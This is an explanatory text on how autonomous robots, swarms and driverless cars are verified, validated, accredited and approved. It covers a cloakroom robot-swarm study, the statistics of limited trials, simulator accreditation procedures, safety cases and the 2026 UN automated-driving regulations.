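Some of the limits are still impossible to check. One allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Even if the swarm normally had one such collision a day, distinguishing so small a rise from chance would take around eight million days with the fault and as many without it. The researchers validated the limits with an expert's review and simulation, but still kept this one. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet worked through the whole process on an example.

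### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, then checked two requirements for the cloakroom:

- **Fire exit.** No robot may enter a red zone in front of the exit at any time, and no more than one robot at a time may be in the amber buffer zone around it.
- **Density.** Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary when it has not moved for more than ten seconds.

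The density rule comes directly from the AERoS limits, while the fire-exit rule deals with the hazard of blocked paths. The density rule allows nine robots to stand still in a swarm of 100, but none in the study's group of five, because one robot is already 20 per cent of the group.

The robots are discs 25 centimetres across, in an arena 3.7 metres square. They start along the right-hand wall and drive at random until they find one of three carriers, which are small platforms for transporting jackets. A robot drives under a carrier, lifts it and takes it back to the wall. The red zone measures 85 by 185 centimetres and lies in the bottom left corner, with an amber margin 50 centimetres wide. Each run lasts 200 seconds.

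| Level | Runs | How it represents the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | Robots detect every object perfectly, and carriers vanish once delivered |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | Includes gravity, friction, collisions and noise, and uses the code that runs on the real robots |
| Physical trials | 5 | Real robots, with outside cameras to record their positions |

The researchers checked only the fire-exit rule at all three levels. They checked the density rule with the simple simulation and a formal model built from its data, and found that the swarm broke that rule too.

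### A formal model built from simulation data

Like the counting models described earlier, the formal model does not distinguish one robot from another. A robot can be searching, picking up or dropping off, and can be avoiding an obstacle during any of these. The researchers sampled every 50th of the simple simulation's 10,000 time steps, which left 200 steps of one second each. They averaged the data over all 1,000 runs, calculated the probability of a robot being in each state at each step, and sorted these probabilities into five levels. The detailed simulation supplied data for a similar model of the fire-exit rule.

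They then wrote properties for PRISM to check. One was

P=? [F≤*T* red],

which asks for the probability that a robot enters the red zone within *T* steps. F is PRISM's letter for ◇, "at some moment". A yes-or-no version, A[G ¬red], states that no robot is in the red zone at any moment on any path. It fails in the model of the simple simulation, where PRISM's counterexample reaches the red zone at step 11, about 11 seconds into the run. Another property showed that these robots spent more time avoiding things than working, so the swarm could end up constantly in motion without delivering anything.

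A formal model can corroborate a simulation only if their results could have differed, which was hardly possible here because the model was built from the detailed simulation. PRISM found 46 states out of 200 in which the next step would put a robot in the red zone. The probabilities for these states also add up to 46, so each of them is exactly 1. In the detailed simulation itself, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds out of 200, so PRISM had in effect counted the same seconds again. If the simulated robots turned too sharply, the model would contain the same error.

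Webster and colleagues warn that running both a model checker and tests on one model exposes both to the same modelling mistakes. Their own first model of the handover was badly wrong, but they had not built it from the simulation, so they could learn something from the disagreement between 100 and 80 per cent.

The verification work on the cloakroom did expose one mistake. The simple simulation originally had no state for dropping off a carrier, and robots went straight from picking one up to searching for the next. The verification engineers pointed this out, and the designers added the state. In this case the benefit came from having a second group examine the design.

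### Simulated and measured times

At every level, robots broke the fire-exit rule. The levels differed in how long the violations lasted.

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The violation is no surprise, because the robots could not recognise the exit. The tape on the floor was only for the human observers. The red zone takes up about 11 per cent of the arena, so if five robots wandered evenly over the whole floor, at least one would be in the zone 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.885⁵), or about 91 seconds per run. The carriers' starting positions probably made the violation worse. If the researchers measured these positions from the middle of the arena, as their symmetry suggests, one of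 the three carriers started exactly on the corner of the red zone.

The researchers write that a robot in the red zone also counted as being in the amber zone. The two amber times in the detailed simulation should therefore add up to at least the 46 seconds for the red zone, but they come to 42 seconds. Either these averages follow a different rule or one of them is wrong.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, such as a floor with the wrong friction. The performance gap is the resulting difference in how well the same controller does:

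performance gap = |average result in simulation − average result in reality|.

The swarm spent 46 seconds in the red zone in simulation and 73 seconds in the arena, a reality gap of 27 seconds. The survey argues that removing the reality gap completely is neither possible nor necessary. Whether 27 seconds matters depends on the requirement. Under a rule that no robot may enter the zone, the swarm fails in both settings. If the rule had instead allowed an average of 60 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in the arena.

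Simulated and real performance can differ widely even for single robots. In *RoboFACTS*, Lorite-Mora (2026) cites a comparison of robot navigation in which simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.18 under the settings of a 2019 competition. The correlation rose to 0.84 after researchers tuned the simulator.

Groups of robots add errors that tests of one robot cannot show. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) argues that moving a swarm from simulation to hardware is more than the single-robot problem repeated many times. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), for example, the real robots had a built-in protection layer that the simulator lacked, so they slowed down and turned away, or stopped farther apart, when they met. In a task that involved controlling their speed, they did better in reality than in simulation.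 In two tasks where robots seldom met, the layer made no significant difference.

The cloakroom measurements also have gaps. The cameras could not detect a robot's markers when, for instance, it was underneath a carrier. Position data were available for 79 to 90 per cent of the recorded time, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. The researchers filled each missing second with the available reading nearest in time. A robot that disappeared at the edge of the red zone could therefore be counted as inside for another 11 seconds after leaving, and a robot that entered during a gap could go unnoticed for as long. In each trial, 100 to 210 of the 1,000 robot-seconds were missing, which is large compared with the 27-second difference of interest.

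### What five trials can show

The researchers report the average times without their spread, so readers cannot tell whether 46 and 73 seconds differ by more than chance. Suppose individual runs varied with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The standard error of the difference between ten simulations and five trials would be

30 × √(1/10 + 1/5) ≈ 16 seconds,

and chance alone would produce a difference of 27 seconds or more in about one comparison in ten. With a standard deviation of 15 seconds, it would do so less than once in a hundred. The raw data are public, so anyone could calculate the actual figure.

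If the five trials had gone perfectly, they would have shown very little. When *n* independent trials all succeed, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is

0.025^(1/*n*).

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that 20 successes in 20 trials put the lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate at 83.2 per cent. The limit is 69 per cent for ten out of ten and only 48 per cent for five out of five. Raising it to 99 per cent would take 367 trials without a violation, or about 20 hours in the arena. Even a swarm that kept the exit clear in 99 per cent of 200-second periods would break the rule at least once in nearly a third of two-hour events.

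These figures also assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials sharing a set-up or an operator may not be. For example, one badly calibrated camera would affect all five trials in the same way.

A physical trial can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In Lorite-Mora's laboratory, the software recorded 48 seconds of a supposed flight while the drone sat on the ground with its emergency stop still engaged. His framework now checks the equipment before each trial and the recording afterwards, and counts only the trials that pass both checks. Without these checks, invalid trials would have raised the measured error in one experiment by 7 per cent. Someone comparing the results with a simulation might then have tried to correct the simulator, when the fault was in the trials.

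Simulation can make a few physical trials more informative if researchers pair the two. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The researchers simulate a large number of situations, choose some of them at random, and stage those for real as well. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

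average of all simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, whatever its cause. With very many simulations, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from that term. If real and simulated results vary equally and have a correlation *ρ*, the term's variance is 2(1 − *ρ*) times that of an estimate from the real trials alone. For the navigation correlation of 0.84, this factor is 0.32, so each real trial is worth about three without simulation. For the navigation correlation of 0.18, it is 1.64, so the simulations make the estimate worse.

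Abeywickrama and colleagues did not pair their runs. Pairing might not have helped much, because the robots steer at random, so even runs with identical starting positions would soon diverge.

Teams can also use simulation to decide which physical trials to run. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used it to select test cases for a real car on a track, and concluded that it can be effective. A cloakroom team could do the same by running real trials from the starting positions that let simulated robots reach the exit soonest.

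### Agreement on danger and agreement on safety

A rule that contains the word "never" fails as soon as one robot breaks it. The real robots entered the red zone, and the small number of trials and the gaps in tracking do not change that. In simulation, robots with somewhat different controllers did the same in two other versions of the arena, so the cause was not a peculiarity of the laboratory floor. Together, these results are strong evidence for a developer who has to justify the cost of a redesign.

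A violation that appears only in simulation is weaker evidence of a fault in the real robot. Webster and colleagues' simulated robot dropped the table leg in a fifth of its runs. A team relying on this figure would have put a lot of work into fixing a gripper that mostly worked.

Proofs, simulations and physical trials can together show that a system is safe only if they cover every case that matters between them. People hope that different kinds of evidence will make up for one another's weaknesses. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compare this hope with the use of two different programs for the same job. Two arguments might give more confidence than one, just as the two programs might be more reliable together than either is alone.

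The benefit of combining methods depends on how much their mistakes differ. Suppose a simulation and a set of physical trials would each pass an unsafe swarm one time in ten. If their errors are independent, an unsafe swarm would pass both only one time in a hundred. But a formal model that reuses the simulation's data passes whatever the simulation passes, so an unsafe swarm would still pass that pair of checks one time in ten.

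Methods can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. The cloakroom study included no guests at any level. Anyone standing in the middle of the arena would be within 3 metres of every robot, and under the AERoS limits the whole swarm would have to slow to an eighth of its top speed or less. All the methods could therefore agree, yet the swarm could behave quite differently when guests are present.

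Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the fire exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to avoid it. If they then repeated the five trials and saw no violation, the swarm could still be one that breaks the rule in half of all runs. Human bodies also weaken Bluetooth signals, so the repaired swarm could pass at every level and still block the exit when the room fills with people. Chance and colleagues argue that even corroborated evidence may not be enough for systems that work in very varied conditions, and that checks should continue during operation. In the cloakroom, a sensor on the exit itself could detect a blockage without relying on the robots or the beacon.

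## When is a simulation good enough to be accepted as evidence?

The simulated cloakroom robots spent less time in front of the fire exit than the real ones. A simulator with that fault might still be good enough to compare two designs, but not to predict how long the exit will be blocked. An accreditation authority has to judge whether the simulator is good enough for each stated use.

### From a stated use to a decision

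Suppose the operator of a driverless car wants to show by simulation that it stops in time for pedestrians. The operator first writes down the simulation's intended use. The car travels at 50 kilometres per hour on dry asphalt, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and the car has to stop at least 1 metre short of the pedestrian. The simulation's output is the stopping distance, measured from where the car is when the pedestrian appears.

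Next, the operator sets acceptance criteria, which limit how wrong the simulator may be. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for people who test US military equipment, requires an accreditation plan with these criteria at the start of the process. Otherwise, someone who has already seen the results could choose a tolerance that the simulator meets. Here, the operator accepts an error of up to 0.3 metres in the average stopping distance, so a simulated stop passes only if it leaves at least 1.3 metres.

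The developers then verify the code. They can start by testing the program on a case that has an exact answer. A car that brakes at a constant 8 m/s² from 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 m/s) needs *v*²/2*a*, or 12.1 metres, to stop. A program that moves the car in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, gets 12.8 metres. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error falls to about 7 centimetres. This check doesn't show how real brakes behave, but it can reveal programming errors that might otherwise be mistaken for their behaviour.

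Validation compares simulated stops with stops measured under matching conditions. Afterwards the developers record the limitations, such as speeds, road surfaces and loads for which they have no measurements. The accreditation authority then accepts the simulator, rejects it, or accepts it for part of the intended use.

### Simulated and measured stopping distances

Suppose the simulator gives an average stopping distance of 18.4 metres, and 25 stops on a test track average 19.2 metres. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The difference is

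*E* = 18.4 − 19.2 = −0.8 m.

The true error of the simulator may be somewhat different, because neither average is exact. Individual stops vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which makes the average of 25 uncertain by 0.5/√25 = 0.1 metres. The measuring equipment adds another 0.1 metres. The simulator's inputs, mainly the grip of the road, add 0.15 metres. If these three are independent, the combined uncertainty is

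*u* = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.2 m.

With roughly 95 per cent confidence, the simulator's stopping distance is between 0.4 and 1.2 metres too short. Even the smaller error exceeds the tolerance of 0.3 metres, so the simulator fails.

The failure matters because the simulated car stops 1.6 metres from the pedestrian and passes, while the real car stops 0.8 metres away on average and breaks the rule. If the real stopping distances follow a normal distribution, about one in 18 is longer than 20 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian. A simulator with the right average but no variation between stops would show no collisions, so the criteria for this use ought to cover the spread of the results as well as the average.

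A traffic planner might use the same simulator to estimate how much road a fleet of these cars takes up. An error of 2 metres would make little difference to that estimate, and the whole range from 0.4 to 1.2 metres is below that, so the simulator passes for this use with the same code and the same 25 stops.

With a tolerance of 1 metre, the comparison would be inconclusive, because the true error could be on either side of the limit. More stops would hardly help, because they reduce only the random part of the uncertainty and not the errors in the measuring equipment or in the estimate of the road's grip. This is why the Department of Defense manual requires developers to estimate both kinds of uncertainty.

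The developers could also weaken the simulated brakes until the simulator gives 19.2 metres. That may well improve the simulator, but under the manual they cannot validate a model on the data they used to fit it. They would need to measure new stops, just as the retuned models of the table-leg handover would have needed tests with new volunteers.

Other speeds need their own measurements. An error of 0.8 metres at 50 kilometres per hour would grow to 3.2 metres at 100 if the simulated brakes are too strong, because that error grows with the square of the speed. It would only double, to 1.6 metres, if the simulated car reacts too quickly. Stops at a single speed cannot show which fault is present, so the traffic planner's simulator passes at 50 kilometres per hour but might fail at 100. Where there are no live data, the manual allows other evidence, such as expert review or comparison with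 a more detailed model, but it warns that the lack of live data may rule out accreditation for those conditions.

### Who decides, and what they write down

In US military testing, the manager of a simulator is responsible for verifying and validating it, but somebody else accredits it. For operational tests, in which troops try out equipment under realistic conditions, the agency in charge of the tests accredits the simulator, and normally has to do so before the runs that count as evidence. For major programmes, the Pentagon's test director also reviews the reports and analyses the results independently.

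A tester may know little about some of what a simulator represents, so DoD's instruction lets certain organisations make the final decision on validation in their own field. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, decides whether a simulated foreign force is accurate enough. The instruction also requires a written record of the simulator's version, its intended use, the criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results and limitations, and who made the decision.

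The templates come from the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), usually called MIL-STD-3022, which has four documents:

- an accreditation plan, with the intended use and the criteria
- a verification and validation plan, with the tests and the data they need
- a verification and validation report, with the results and limitations
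- an accreditation report, with the assessment and the decision

Different groups normally write these documents at different times, though they share much of their information. DoD's instruction recommends the templates, while the test manual requires the format for verification and validation plans.

NATO projects commonly follow the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation, which structures the work as an argument. The team starts from the decision the user has to make, divides it into criteria, and works out what evidence would satisfy each one. It then reasons from the evidence back to a recommendation. This structure makes missing evidence easier to notice, because it leaves a criterion unsupported. The user still has to decide whether to accept the simulation.

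### Underwater vehicles that hunt mines together

These procedures are harder to apply when the simulation is a federation, in which several simulators, and sometimes real hardware, run together as one. NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, uses federations to test underwater vehicles that search for sea mines as a team. In 2018 its researchers and their colleagues published a process for accrediting federations.

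The centre connects its simulators through the High Level Architecture, an IEEE standard. Each simulator publishes some data, such as a vehicle's position, and subscribes to the data it needs from others. A later paper from the centre, *Modelling and Simulation Tools for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2019), lists the parts of a typical federation.

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
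| Command system | Sends missions to the vehicles |
| Back seat | Chooses what a vehicle does, given its mission and surroundings |
| Front seat | Turns those choices into commands for motors and sensors |
| Communication simulator | Adds noise, travel time and interference to messages |
| Physics and environment simulators | Calculate how the vehicles move in the water |
| Virtual environment | Draws the scene in three dimensions |

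Early in a project, every part may be a simple model of how the real thing should behave. Developers later replace some of these models with the vehicle's own programs, which is called software in the loop. The back-seat program then receives simulated sensor readings and makes decisions as it would at sea. With hardware in the loop, the front seat contains the real vehicle, connected to the federation through the Robot Operating System, a common set of robot software. Tests of the federation then also provide evidence about the vehicle.

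Two IEEE standards already covered the general procedure. IEEE 1730 describes seven steps for building and running a distributed simulation, from setting objectives to analysing results. IEEE 1516.4, an overlay on that standard's predecessor, adds verification, validation and accreditation tasks to the development steps. Neither describes the daily work in much detail. MIL-STD-3022 also covers federations, as the Department of Defense's format for accreditation plans makes clear. The researchers considered it detailed enough, but they thought it lacked guidance specific to federations, so that teams who followed it produced inconsistent plans and reports.

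The researchers replaced the military templates with their own guide and three templates, and kept the outputs consistent with the IEEE standards. The guide takes a team through each phase, with links to the part of the template it should fill in. The templates for the whole federation cover four things:

1. a description of the federation, with its goals, requirements, acceptance criteria, design and shared data format
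2. plans for accreditation, verification and validation, including who does each task and which real-world data the team will use for comparison
3. the results of verification and validation
4. the accreditation report, with recommendations to the user

A shorter template covers each simulator, including the data it publishes and the data it takes from others. The process favours testing the connected federation wherever possible, so most results go into the federation's report. Testing this way is sensible when the main worry is how the parts fit together. But if a federation test fails, the team needs good tests of the separate parts to find out which one was responsible.

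In September 2017, the researchers tested the connection between La Spezia and a laptop at a robotics event in Piombino. At La Spezia, one simulator defined the mission area and the seabed, and another placed 100 targets on it at random. The laptop received the information and displayed the scene. The data travelled over the public internet through an encrypted connection that met NATO's security rules.

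The demonstration showed that simulators in two places could share a scene securely. None of its three steps involved a vehicle searching for a target or two vehicles cooperating, and nobody compared the results with measurements from the sea. The team had carried out only the initial phases of its process, its acceptance criteria were preliminary, and it had yet to involve the end user more. The demonstration is therefore no evidence that the simulation was valid, and it doesn't support the claim that the templates make accreditation leaner and more consistent. Several teams would have to assess the same federation, some with the old templates and some with the new, to test that claim.

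By 2019, the centre had used twelve simulated trials to assess a vehicle's path planning when searching for mines, and an experiment on collaborative missions was under way. *Modelling and Simulation Tools for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Systems* reports no comparison with trials at sea. Such comparisons are expensive and may not show whether the simulator is accurate. For example, if a simulated team finds 90 per cent of the mines and the real team finds 16 of 20 dummies on the seabed, the real team's true success rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The simulated rate might therefore be almost exactly right or far too high.

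### Valid simulators in an invalid federation

A federation of simulators can give wrong results even if each simulator is accurate. The Department of Defense manual warns that accredited models may be built on different assumptions about their inputs and outputs, and it requires a working group to verify and validate the connections between them.

Time steps are a common source of trouble. Suppose two underwater vehicles approach each other at 1.5 metres per second each. The first vehicle's simulator updates ten times a second and the second's only once. Just before the second simulator updates, the first is using a position for the second vehicle that is almost a second old and about 1.5 metres too far away. If the first vehicle turns aside when the gap appears to be 4 metres, the real gap may be 2.5. The High Level Architecture can make the faster simulator wait for the slower one, which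 keeps messages in the right order but does not supply the missing positions. A real vehicle in the loop cannot wait, so every simulator connected to it must run in real time.

Simulators may also use different maps. Suppose the environment simulator puts a mine on the seabed at a depth of 20 metres, but the sonar simulator has a more detailed map on which the seabed at that spot is 19.6 metres deep. In the sonar simulator, the mine is therefore under 40 centimetres of sand and may not show up. Both maps could agree with the survey to within half a metre, and each would be adequate alone. The developers would see a vehicle pass over a mine without detecting it and might spend weeks looking for a fault in its search software.

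Simulated communications are often faster and more reliable than real ones. Underwater vehicles usually send messages by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1.5 kilometres in seawater, and many messages are lost. Suppose two vehicles must exchange three messages for one to hand over part of its search area to the other. If each message has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the exchange succeeds without repeats only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). In a federation of simulations with perfect communications, it always succeeds.

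The centre's communication simulator is meant to prevent this, but it can delay or lose only the messages that pass through it. The federation also carries every vehicle's true position, because the program that draws the scene needs it. If a developer lets a vehicle's back seat subscribe to those positions directly, the vehicles will coordinate well by using information that they could never have at sea. Each simulator would still pass its own tests, but someone who read the list of data that each simulator takes from the others could see the mistake.

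### Driving simulators

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale, and UN driving rules now require evidence that their simulations are credible. In the University of Warwick report *Simulation Verification & Validation*, Zhang found limited evidence from industry or academia on how to validate a driving simulator. The report's method separates moving objects from their surroundings.

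For the moving parts, engineers compare simulation and reality at four levels: the traffic as a whole, the vehicle, the systems inside it, and its sensors. Each level needs its own comparison. For traffic or a single vehicle, matching the simulated paths to real ones may be enough. For a camera, the simulated images may also have to be realistic, since a car could follow the right path in simulation only because the simulated road has no glare.

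To check the simulated surroundings, the Warwick team scans a real street with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and compares the scan with the street's digital copy. An average over the whole scan could hide a serious error. If the copy lacks a bollard that accounts for 200 of a million scan points, and each of those points is half a metre out, the average error rises by only a tenth of a millimetre. Engineers also need to check the largest local errors, because a car has to avoid bollards.

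Zhang also distinguishes validating the simulator from testing the car. After each run, engineers should first check that the intended situation occurred. If the simulated car slows down so early that the other driver never cuts in, it has not passed the cut-in test.

If engineers stage on a track only the scenarios that look dangerous in simulation, they can find the simulator's false alarms but not the dangerous scenarios that looked harmless. To estimate how common those are, they could also stage a random sample of the scenarios that looked harmless. If they staged 60 and none produced a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 20 of the rest would.

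### Is accreditation paperwork?

The complaint that accreditation is mostly paperwork is partly justified. The four documents repeat much of the same information, and a team can fill in every section without learning anything about its simulator. For instance, a report might present a convincing picture of a seabed with 100 mines as evidence that the simulator is valid. Writing such a report also takes time that the team could spend on the test track.

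Some of the paperwork does prevent particular mistakes, though. If the intended use and tolerance are written down, nobody can mistake the traffic planner's approval for an approval for pedestrian safety. A record of the data developers used for tuning shows whether they also validated the simulation on it, and a list of subscriptions can reveal that a simulated vehicle receives data the real one would not have. These are good reasons to expect accreditation to help, but they do not measure how many bad decisions it has prevented.

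The effort can also be balanced against the importance and risk of the decision, as is DoD policy. Hall and Turner's *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* describes a process at a US naval aviation centre that concentrates on reducing the risk of the particular use, and presents it as workable whatever the availability and quality of the validation data. For the traffic planner, an expert's review and a few measured stops might be enough. For the pedestrian test, the error of 0.8 metres would still be unknown without measurements, so a risk assessment could only conclude that a serious risk remained.

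The records are most likely to be useful when the software is updated. An accreditation applies to a specific version, and a driving simulator may change every few weeks. If the developers kept the measurements from the 25 stops, with the speed, load and road conditions for each, they can compare a new version with them in minutes instead of repeating the track tests, as they would have to if they had kept only a certificate.

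## Who approves an autonomous system, and on what evidence?

Results from an accredited simulator count as evidence, but someone must still decide whether the car, robot or weapon itself may operate. A public authority usually decides for cars, a group of senior officials for some American weapons, and perhaps only the owner for a robot that never leaves one office. From 2027, carmakers in many countries will have to submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo already uses for its own releases.

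### A safety case for an office robot

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), offers a pattern for a safety argument that developers can fill in for their own system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Two claims support it, that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it stays safe if it ends up outside. To support the first claim, developers identify the hazardous scenarios inside the domain and write down how the system must behave in them. They then show that each level of the design, from the whole machine downwards, meets the resulting requirements.

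One of the examples in the guidance is a robot that carries small packages around an office. A fragment of its safety case might look like this, with invented tests and numbers:

- **Claim:** The robot does not run into closed doors.
- **Argument:** Its lidar detects a closed door from at least 2 metres away, and the robot needs only half a metre to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second.
- **Evidence:** The robot stopped in time in all 300 approaches to closed doors, and brake tests confirmed the stopping distance.
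- **Rebuttal:** All the doors in the trials were wooden. Lidar can miss a translucent door, and the meeting rooms upstairs have glass ones.

Hawkins and colleagues use translucent doors to show that a description of the operating domain can be too coarse. If it lists only "doors", nobody will notice that the trials left out a material that matters. The developers could add another kind of sensor, put markings on the glass, or exclude the upper floor from the operating domain. Excluding the floor still takes work, because somebody may take the robot up in the lift. The robot then has to detect that it has left its domain and do something safe, and the safety case needs evidence that it can.

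By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that the robot hits fewer than one door in 100. If it approaches 200 closed doors a day, that rate would still allow up to two collisions daily. To support a limit of one collision per working year of 250 days, the robot would need about 150,000 approaches without a collision. The developers therefore have to rely mostly on the argument about detection and stopping distances, and that argument fails for glass.

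At certain points in the pattern, developers also have to argue that their supporting material is good enough. They have to do this for the list of hazardous scenarios, because a safety case can look complete when the list is not. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. They recommend having experienced people with different roles review the list, and comparing it with what systems encounter in the field.

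The guidance relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", which depends on how people perceive the risk, what benefits they expect, and ethical questions that York treats elsewhere. A sound argument can therefore show that a system meets a standard that is too low. The developer writes the safety case and also wants approval, so it matters a good deal whether the reviewer looks for rebuttals like the glass doors.

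### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations, and they describe this assessment as more legal than scientific. When they wrote in 2020, most standards gave little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty, and engineers could not turn the written standards into formal specifications for a verification tool.

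The proposal divides a machine's decisions into three layers so that an authority can ask for different evidence about each. The examples and suggested evidence below show how this could work for a car.

| Layer | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Brake when an obstacle appears | Tests, control theory and runtime monitors |
| Rules | Keep to the speed limit and stop at red lights | Proofs about the decision-making program |
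| Principles | Decide whether to cross the centre line to avoid a crash | A public decision about priorities, then a proof that the program follows them |

This division suits the available methods, because developers can prove what a program decides but not that its camera recognises every red light. An authority would also have to settle openly when a machine may break a rule. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, because saving one person does not justify endangering another. A car built to speed in an emergency might be acceptable in another country but illegal in Germany.

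The proposal works best when the machine has separate layers. Some driverless cars use an "end-to-end" system, in which a single learned model does everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns in a UN working group that people cannot easily see how such a model decides, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises papers on vehicle regulation. A developer could put a separate program around the model to block forbidden actions, and an authority could then check that program's rules. Otherwise the authority would have to judge the car almost entirely by its behaviour.

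### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum held two votes on identical sets of rules, because countries belong to two different treaties.

Under the 1958 agreement, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185. The agreement has 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. More than half of them voted, all in favour. A vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks.

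Under the 1998 agreement, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, approved the same rules in the form of Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, and the regulation has no force until a country puts it into domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process for all or part of the text. A country that finds it cannot do so must give the reason in writing.

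Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties, at least 13 of the 62, object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast an earlier date, about a month after the vote.

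The proposed UN Regulation on automated driving systems covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). It excludes pavement robots and drones. The vehicle must perform the whole driving task within its operating domain, though at Level 3, the lowest level in scope, a person must be ready to take over when the vehicle signals. The overall requirement is to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

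The manufacturer has to provide four kinds of evidence. One is a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors examine these procedures as well as the car. Under draft guidance, they should check, for example, who is responsible for safety in the company and how the company involves its staff.

The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that each kind of test is credible. For simulation, showing this resembles the accreditation steps already described. An amendment from June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Authorities audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

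The safety case brings these results together as claims, arguments and evidence. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. Countries that adopt the technical regulation may assign the review to another assessor.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authorities. The vehicles must also store safety data, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

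### What monitoring would detect

The reporting thresholds determine how much the authorities will learn. A rule that counted only injuries would have missed Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes. The UN system covers more than injuries, but it has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal in which SAE, the engineers' association that defines the levels of driving automation, pointed out two of them. The draft text did not require a report when a car in difficulty stopped in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A car that stopped across the exit of a fire station might therefore not appear in the reports on failed stops.

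Authorities could also track signs of danger before any crash occurs. A European Commission paper from October 2026 describes a test of two such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary drivers. The more accurate sign was the distance to the vehicle in front, with an "area under the curve" of 0.883. This means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

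That is good for comparing fleets but poor for predicting individual crashes. Suppose an alarm sounds before 80 per cent of crashes and in 20 per cent of normal stretches, which is consistent with a figure of 0.883. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, the alarm sounds about 2,500 times for each crash it predicts. A sudden rise in alarms after a software update would still be worth investigating. However, the drivers in SHRP2 were human, and an automated car that reacts faster may be able to follow more closely at the same risk.

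### Why the UN rules have few pass marks

Conventional vehicle rules often specify a test and a limit. For brakes, an authority can fix the speed, load and road surface, and measure the stopping distance. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the group that drafted the UN rules, said in March 2026 that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

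One reason is that automated vehicles differ too much for a single set of tests. A motorway lorry and a city robotaxi meet different dangers, and a fixed test might favour one design over another. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, describes the rules as technology-neutral and not tied to any particular use. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that driving is too complex for any single validation method to be enough. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also preferred performance-based to prescriptive requirements in its comments to the US government (AAMVA, 2026).

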